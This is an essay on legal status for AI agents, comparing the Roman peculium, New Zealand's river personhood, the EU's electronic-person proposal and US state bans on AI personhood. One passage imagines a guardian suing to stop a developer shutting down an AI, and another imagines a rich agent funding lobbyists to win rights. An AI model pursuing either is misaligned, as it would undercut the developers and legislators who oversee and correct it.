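An AI agent can have money to trade with even if neither it nor a company set up around it is a legal person. Similarly, Roman law classed enslaved people as property but allowed them to run businesses. More recently, New Zealand made a river a legal person and appointed people to act for it, the European Parliament suggested a special status for robots, and several American states have ruled out personhood for AI.

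### The fund that a Roman slave managed

Enslaved people in Rome could own nothing, but many masters let them manage a fund called the peculium, which might include cash, a workshop or a flock of sheep. The fund legally belonged to the master, although slaves often built up much of it themselves and hoped to buy their freedom with it. The writer Pliny the Younger let his slaves leave their possessions by a kind of will, but only to other members of his household.

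These slaves were human beings whom the law denied personhood. A master could keep a shop and sell the man who had run it well for twenty years. The law of slavery is not a model for how to treat anyone. It is relevant to AI agents only on the narrower question of how much a master owed to outsiders who had done business with his slave.

Gaius, in *The Four Commentaries of Gaius*, a second-century textbook better known as his *Institutes*, explains the rules. If a slave traded without the master's consent, the master owed the resulting debts only up to the value of the peculium, after deducting anything the slave owed him. Four circumstances could increase what the creditor received:

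1. *The master had ordered the deal.* He then owed the whole debt, because the outsider had relied on the master's credit and not the slave's.
2. *The master had put the slave in charge of a ship, a shop or another business.* He owed the whole of any debt that the slave ran up for that business. The same rule applied if the manager was a free person.
3. *The master's property had benefited.* If the slave spent borrowed money on propping up the master's house, for example, the master had to repay that part in full.
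4. *The master knew that the slave was trading with the fund.* He then lost his right to take his own share first, and had to divide the trading assets with the other creditors in proportion to what each was owed.

Suppose a slave named Stichus has a fund of 1,000 sesterces, all of it in his trade. He owes his master 500 and has borrowed 1,500 from Titius.

| Circumstances | What Titius can recover |
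|---|---|
| The master knew nothing of the trade | 500 |
| The master knew that Stichus was trading | 750 |
| The master knew nothing, but 600 of the loan repaired his house | 1,100 |
| The master ordered the loan, or Stichus borrowed it for a shop he managed for the master | 1,500 |

Roman jurists made shipowners pay in full on a captain's contracts because a merchant dealing with a captain in a strange port often had no time to investigate him. An ordinary sailor's contracts did not bind the owner, because the owner had not put the sailor in charge.

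All these rules concerned debts from business deals. If a slave stole or caused damage, the master could use noxal surrender, as with an animal.

#### A capped budget for an AI agent

The legal scholar Ugo Pagallo proposed a "digital peculium" in *The Laws of Robots* (2013). Each robot would have a fund to back the contracts it made. This would protect its owner from ruin, and the people who dealt with the robot would know that there was something to collect. In *From Slaves to Synths?*, Chesterman (2026) quotes Pagallo's description of the peculium in Roman slave law as a "proto-limited liability company". Chesterman is unimpressed by the precedent, pointing out that legislators can already create such funds and that the abandoned law of slavery is not the strongest reason to do so.

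That is a fair criticism of the precedent as an argument, but the Roman rules are still worth knowing in detail because they were much harder on masters than the comparison with a limited company suggests. A retailer that puts an AI agent in charge of ordering stock has done roughly what a master did by appointing a slave to run a shop. Under the Roman rule, the retailer would owe in full every debt the agent ran up for the business. The cap on liability would protect only someone who handed an agent £500 and left it to trade on its own account. Even that person would lose priority over the other creditors, since people who give an agent money to trade with usually know that it is trading.

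A modern version could improve on the Roman one. A lender in Rome would have struggled to find out how much the fund held or how much of it the master would claim. A payment network could show a seller an agent's remaining budget before the sale. Legislators could also rank the owner's claims last in every case, so that an owner could not empty the fund by calling the money in it a loan.

None of this requires the agent to be a person. Chesterman mentions the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every American state has adopted. It already lets software make binding contracts for the people who use it. A statute could add a budget to that arrangement.

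The cap should apply only to people who chose to deal with the agent, because strangers it harms, like the victims of a company's accidents, never had that choice.

### A river with two guardians

The Māori people who live along the Whanganui River, in New Zealand's North Island, regard it as an ancestor. They spent more than a century seeking recognition of their relationship with it. The government settled their claims through the *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017*. The Act makes the river a legal person called Te Awa Tupua, which it defines as "an indivisible and living whole".

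Te Awa Tupua has all the rights, powers, duties and liabilities of a legal person, but two human guardians must exercise them. The tribes with interests in the river nominate one guardian and the government nominates the other. The guardians must act in the river's interests, and the Auditor-General audits their work. They are not personally liable for anything they do as guardians in good faith.

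#### What the river owns and can claim

The river owns the parts of its bed that the Crown used to own, including their gravel and sand. It does not own the water or the fish, and private owners kept their parts of the bed. The guardians cannot sell or mortgage the former Crown land, though they can lease it for less than 35 years. If the river moves onto certain government land, it automatically owns the new bed. It also has a fund for its health, which the Crown started with NZ$30 million.

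The guardians can speak for the river in official proceedings and ask a court to stop a business from using the river's name without permission. Officials who make planning decisions about the river must take its status into account. But nobody needs the guardians' consent to dam the river or take its water. The Act left existing permits in force, so Genesis Energy, a power company, could keep diverting water from the river's upper reaches. The company also appoints a member of the group that draws up a strategy for the river.

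The Act protects the river even when its guardians approve a project. Officials normally stop considering a project's effects on anyone who has agreed to it in writing, but they must still consider its effects on the river after the guardians have agreed.

#### What the river can be liable for

The guardians must meet the river's liabilities in its name. However, the Act excludes some liabilities that would otherwise come with owning the former Crown land, and leaves others with the Crown. The fund is meant to improve the river's health, not to compensate people the river harms.

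An Indian court took less care over liability. In March 2017 the High Court of Uttarakhand declared the Ganges and the Yamuna legal persons and named state officials as their guardians. The state government appealed because it worried that flood victims might sue those officials. India's Supreme Court suspended the ruling in July.

Alexander and colleagues argue that the legal person in such cases is an organisation of humans with rights and duties concerning the river, rather than the river itself, because a legislature can create or abolish a legal person but not a river. The wording of New Zealand's Act, however, treats the river itself, from the mountains to the sea, as the person. This makes little difference in practice, because a human being makes every decision.

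This arrangement would suit an AI system that people wanted to protect. Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI that has preserved a small community's language and history for generations, and that the community now regards as an elder. If the developer planned to shut it down, a guardian could go to court to prevent the shutdown. Leibo and colleagues distinguish this case, in which people have obligations to the AI, from that of an ownerless agent that causes harm and needs obligations of its own.

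Guardians would be much less useful for an agent that trades all night, since they could not keep up with its deals. Their immunity would also be dangerous if an operator could become the guardian of its own agent. There is little reason to make the river's guardians pay for what the river does, because they neither built it nor profit from it, but an operator usually chose the agent and keeps the profit.

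### Europe's "electronic persons"

In February 2017, a month before New Zealand passed its Act, the European Parliament voted by 396 to 123 to ask the European Commission for new rules on robots. Most of its ideas about liability were conventional, such as compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and a register. The last was to create, in the long run, a status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which would be responsible for making good any damage they caused.

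Chesterman groups this with the publicity stunts of the same year, including Saudi Arabia's grant of citizenship to a talking robot named Sophia. That seems unfair to the rest of the resolution, but his objection to the idea is strong. If a driverless car were a legal person, its manufacturer could argue that the car should pay for an accident, which would leave the victim with a claim against a car that owned nothing.

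Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant developed this objection in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017). They accepted that legislators could make AI systems legal persons but argued against doing so. The makers or owners of an electronic person could use it to avoid liability. The electronic person might also violate other people's rights, and courts might have no effective way to hold it accountable. Bryson and her colleagues thought these dangers outweighed any moral interests that personhood might protect in AI systems, since they doubted that such interests existed.

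The International Tin Council is a real example of the first danger. Governments created it by treaty to keep the price of tin steady, and it was a legal person. In 1985 it ran out of money, owing hundreds of millions of pounds. Its creditors, who had known they were trading with the council, sued the member states, including Britain. The House of Lords held that the debts belonged to the council alone. The states eventually paid £182.5 million to settle the claims, well short of what the creditors had lost.

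In April 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, law and other fields sent the Commission an open letter against electronic personhood. They argued that science fiction had led the Parliament to overestimate what robots could do. They also thought no existing form of personhood would fit. If the status resembled a human being's, robots might claim human rights, such as a right to be paid. If it resembled a company's, humans would have to represent and direct the robot.

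The first argument is much less convincing now, because AI agents do many things that nobody told them to do. The argument about companies has held up better. Anyone who proposes creating an electronic person would still have to explain who speaks for it in court and where its money comes from.

The Commission never proposed the status. An expert group it had appointed advised in 2019 that the status was unnecessary, since the law could attribute the harm to existing persons. In October 2020 the Parliament itself declared that AI systems have neither legal personality nor a human conscience. The EU turned to safety rules and product liability instead.

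### American laws against AI personhood

Some American states have passed laws to prevent AI from becoming a legal person. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* counts such bills in twelve states since 2022. Four of the bills have become law, and some of the bills also declare that AI is not conscious.

| State | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Idaho | Law since 2022 |
| North Dakota | Law since April 2023 |
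| Utah | Law since 2024 |
| Tennessee | Apparently law since 2026 |
| Oklahoma | Passed by the House in March 2026, with no report that it has become law |
| Ohio | In committee in June 2026; lapses at the end of the year unless it passes |
| Kentucky | Announced in September 2026 |
| Missouri, South Carolina, Washington, Wisconsin | Bills introduced, with no report that any has become law |

Sources disagree about whether Tennessee's ban has become law. AI Law Wiki's *State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026) reported that the bill was waiting for the governor's signature. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* lists it among the four enacted bans, but The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) described it as pending in late June. Support for such bills can be overwhelming, as in Oklahoma, where the House voted 94 to 2 for its bill,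 according to The Regulatory Review.

The bans differ in scope. Idaho's covers animals and "environmental elements" as well as AI. The Utah Legislature's *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)* includes bodies of water in its definitions, so Utah could not copy New Zealand's treatment of the Whanganui River without changing its law. Ohio's more detailed bill would prevent AI systems from marrying, owning property, holding a leadership position in a business or bearing liability, according to Strohacker's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025).

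#### What the sponsors want

Thaddeus Claggett, who introduced the Ohio bill, gave News From The States a religious reason for it, saying that humans are made in the image of God and machines are not. He also wants courts to say that "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind". Maynard, who sponsored the Oklahoma bill, worried that companies running self-driving cars would blame the technology for crashes, according to Kiowa County Press' *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*. The Kentucky bill would stop people from using AI as a shield against criminal liability, according to James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*.

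Bryson and colleagues expressed the same fear, and it is reasonable. A ban on personhood only partly addresses it. If a retailer's agent wipes a supplier's database, a ban stops the retailer from arguing that the agent owes the damages, but to recover them, the supplier may still have to prove that the retailer was careless. California's rule directly bars defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy and does not address whether an AI can be a person.

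A ban that only denies personhood to AI would also fail to cover companies run by software. In Bayern's company with no members, the company is the legal person, so the software needs no rights of its own. Ohio's bill would cover more of these arrangements because it bars AI from leading a business, but it could also block the A-corp, whose human owners are on record.

#### Are the bans premature?

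The Regulatory Review objects that these laws settle the question permanently while research on AI minds continues. It notes that Anthropic calls the moral status of its own model "deeply uncertain". "Permanently" is too strong, since a legislature can repeal its own statute by an ordinary vote. The objection is stronger against the declarations about consciousness, because a legislature can decide who may own a house, but its vote doesn't affect whether a machine feels anything.

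Heather Alexander and Jonathan Simon, two of the three researchers who compared rivers with fictional persons, agree with Claggett that a talking donkey would not be human. But in *Ohio’s AI personhood ban risks outlawing the future* (2025), they call the Ohio bill overbroad, based on a theory about which kinds of person the law can create.

### One status or many?

Leibo and colleagues think legislators should ask which obligations it would be useful to give an AI system, instead of what the system really is. They borrow the idea from the economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities share fisheries and irrigation systems. Ostrom found that people often divide up the rights that make up ownership. A villager might have the right to use a field but not to sell it. Leibo and colleagues want to divide personhood the same way. An AI might be able to make contracts and suffer penalties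 without having a vote, and without anyone deciding whether it is conscious.

Alexander and colleagues think there are two kinds of legal person, and that confusing them causes problems. The law creates fictional persons, such as companies, for convenience, and can take away their rights or dissolve them. It recognises human beings as persons because of what they already are, and their legal identity brings rights that no government may simply cancel, including the rights to life and to freedom from slavery. A company cannot join this second group, however many rights it gains.

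They test each option by asking whether it would keep the law consistent. They conclude that today's systems, including large language models, should remain things. They also reject fictional personhood as the long-term answer for very humanlike machines. They argue that if people wanted to marry their robot companions, leave them money or set them free, treating the robots as things would produce contradictory rulings, and treating them like companies would not solve the problem for long. They tentatively favour legal identity for a small class of such machines, if anyone ever builds them.

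Legal identity would be very hard to apply to software that can be copied. Under the United Nations' definition, which Alexander and colleagues use, legal identity begins with the registration of a birth and ends with a death certificate. If an AI with a right to life made ten thousand copies of itself, a court would have to decide whether each copy was a new person. If so, switching off the spare copies might count as killing. Alexander and colleagues limit their proposal to systems that are "suitably individuated", which avoids the problem but may exclude most existing AI agents.

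Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue in *The Rights Monster* that humanlike rights require consciousness, and that the design of current neural networks makes consciousness unlikely. They argue that even a conscious AI would not have the right kind of consciousness for personhood, and that the swarm-like nature of the newest systems makes this problem worse. They also oppose corporate personhood for AI.

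The approach of Leibo and colleagues handles copies better, because a legislature could give duties to a whole swarm, or to one account that the swarm shares. Its weakness is the test of usefulness. The peculium was useful for centuries because it let masters profit from trade and gave merchants somebody to sue, but it was a terrible way to treat people. Anyone who applies the test must first decide whose interests count, and that is a large part of the dispute over AI personhood.

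### Can an AI have duties without rights?

O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to give AI agents duties but no rights. The law can create such a status, and American slave states came close to imposing it on enslaved people. Alexander and colleagues regard that as a warning, because a status that was half person and half property produced extreme contradictions in the law and eventually a war.

Those contradictions arose because enslaved people had families, plans and a capacity to suffer, which the law could ignore but not remove. The comparison with AI agents therefore depends on whether they have interests too. Giving an AI agent duties without rights wrongs nobody if it has no interests, but may be a new form of servitude if it does. A legislature unsure whether AI systems have interests could protect them from some kinds of treatment without making them persons, as it does for animals.

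Some duties do seem to need matching rights. An agent with a duty to pay compensation must have money, and before a court takes that money, someone should be able to argue that the agent did nothing wrong. But the agent does not have to hold those rights itself. Stichus owned none of the money in his fund. The *China*'s owners defended their ship in court, and the guardians of the Whanganui would do the same for the river. An AI agent's operator, or a court-appointed guardian, could hold the fund and dispute the claim. This arrangement would protect creditors and honest operators whether or not the agent has any interests.

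A more serious worry is that rights might follow later, whatever the first statute provided. Chesterman observes that the circle of legal persons "rarely shrinks". American companies at first had only the few powers listed in their charters. In 2010 the Supreme Court held that the government could not limit their independent spending on elections, and in 2014 it let some family-owned companies refuse, on religious grounds, to pay for certain kinds of contraception for their staff. The Court extended these rights without needing a new theory of what a company was. In 2014, for example, it reasoned that protecting the companies' rights protected the people who owned them.

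That reasoning would apply easily to an A-corp, which has human owners, and less well to an agent that has none. But a rich agent could pay lawyers and lobbyists to look for other arguments, and judges might find it awkward to deny a fair hearing to a defendant that already had to obey the law. A legislature that wanted to impose duties without granting rights would do well to say so in the statute, have humans control the fund, and make the duties expire after a few years unless it voted to renew them.
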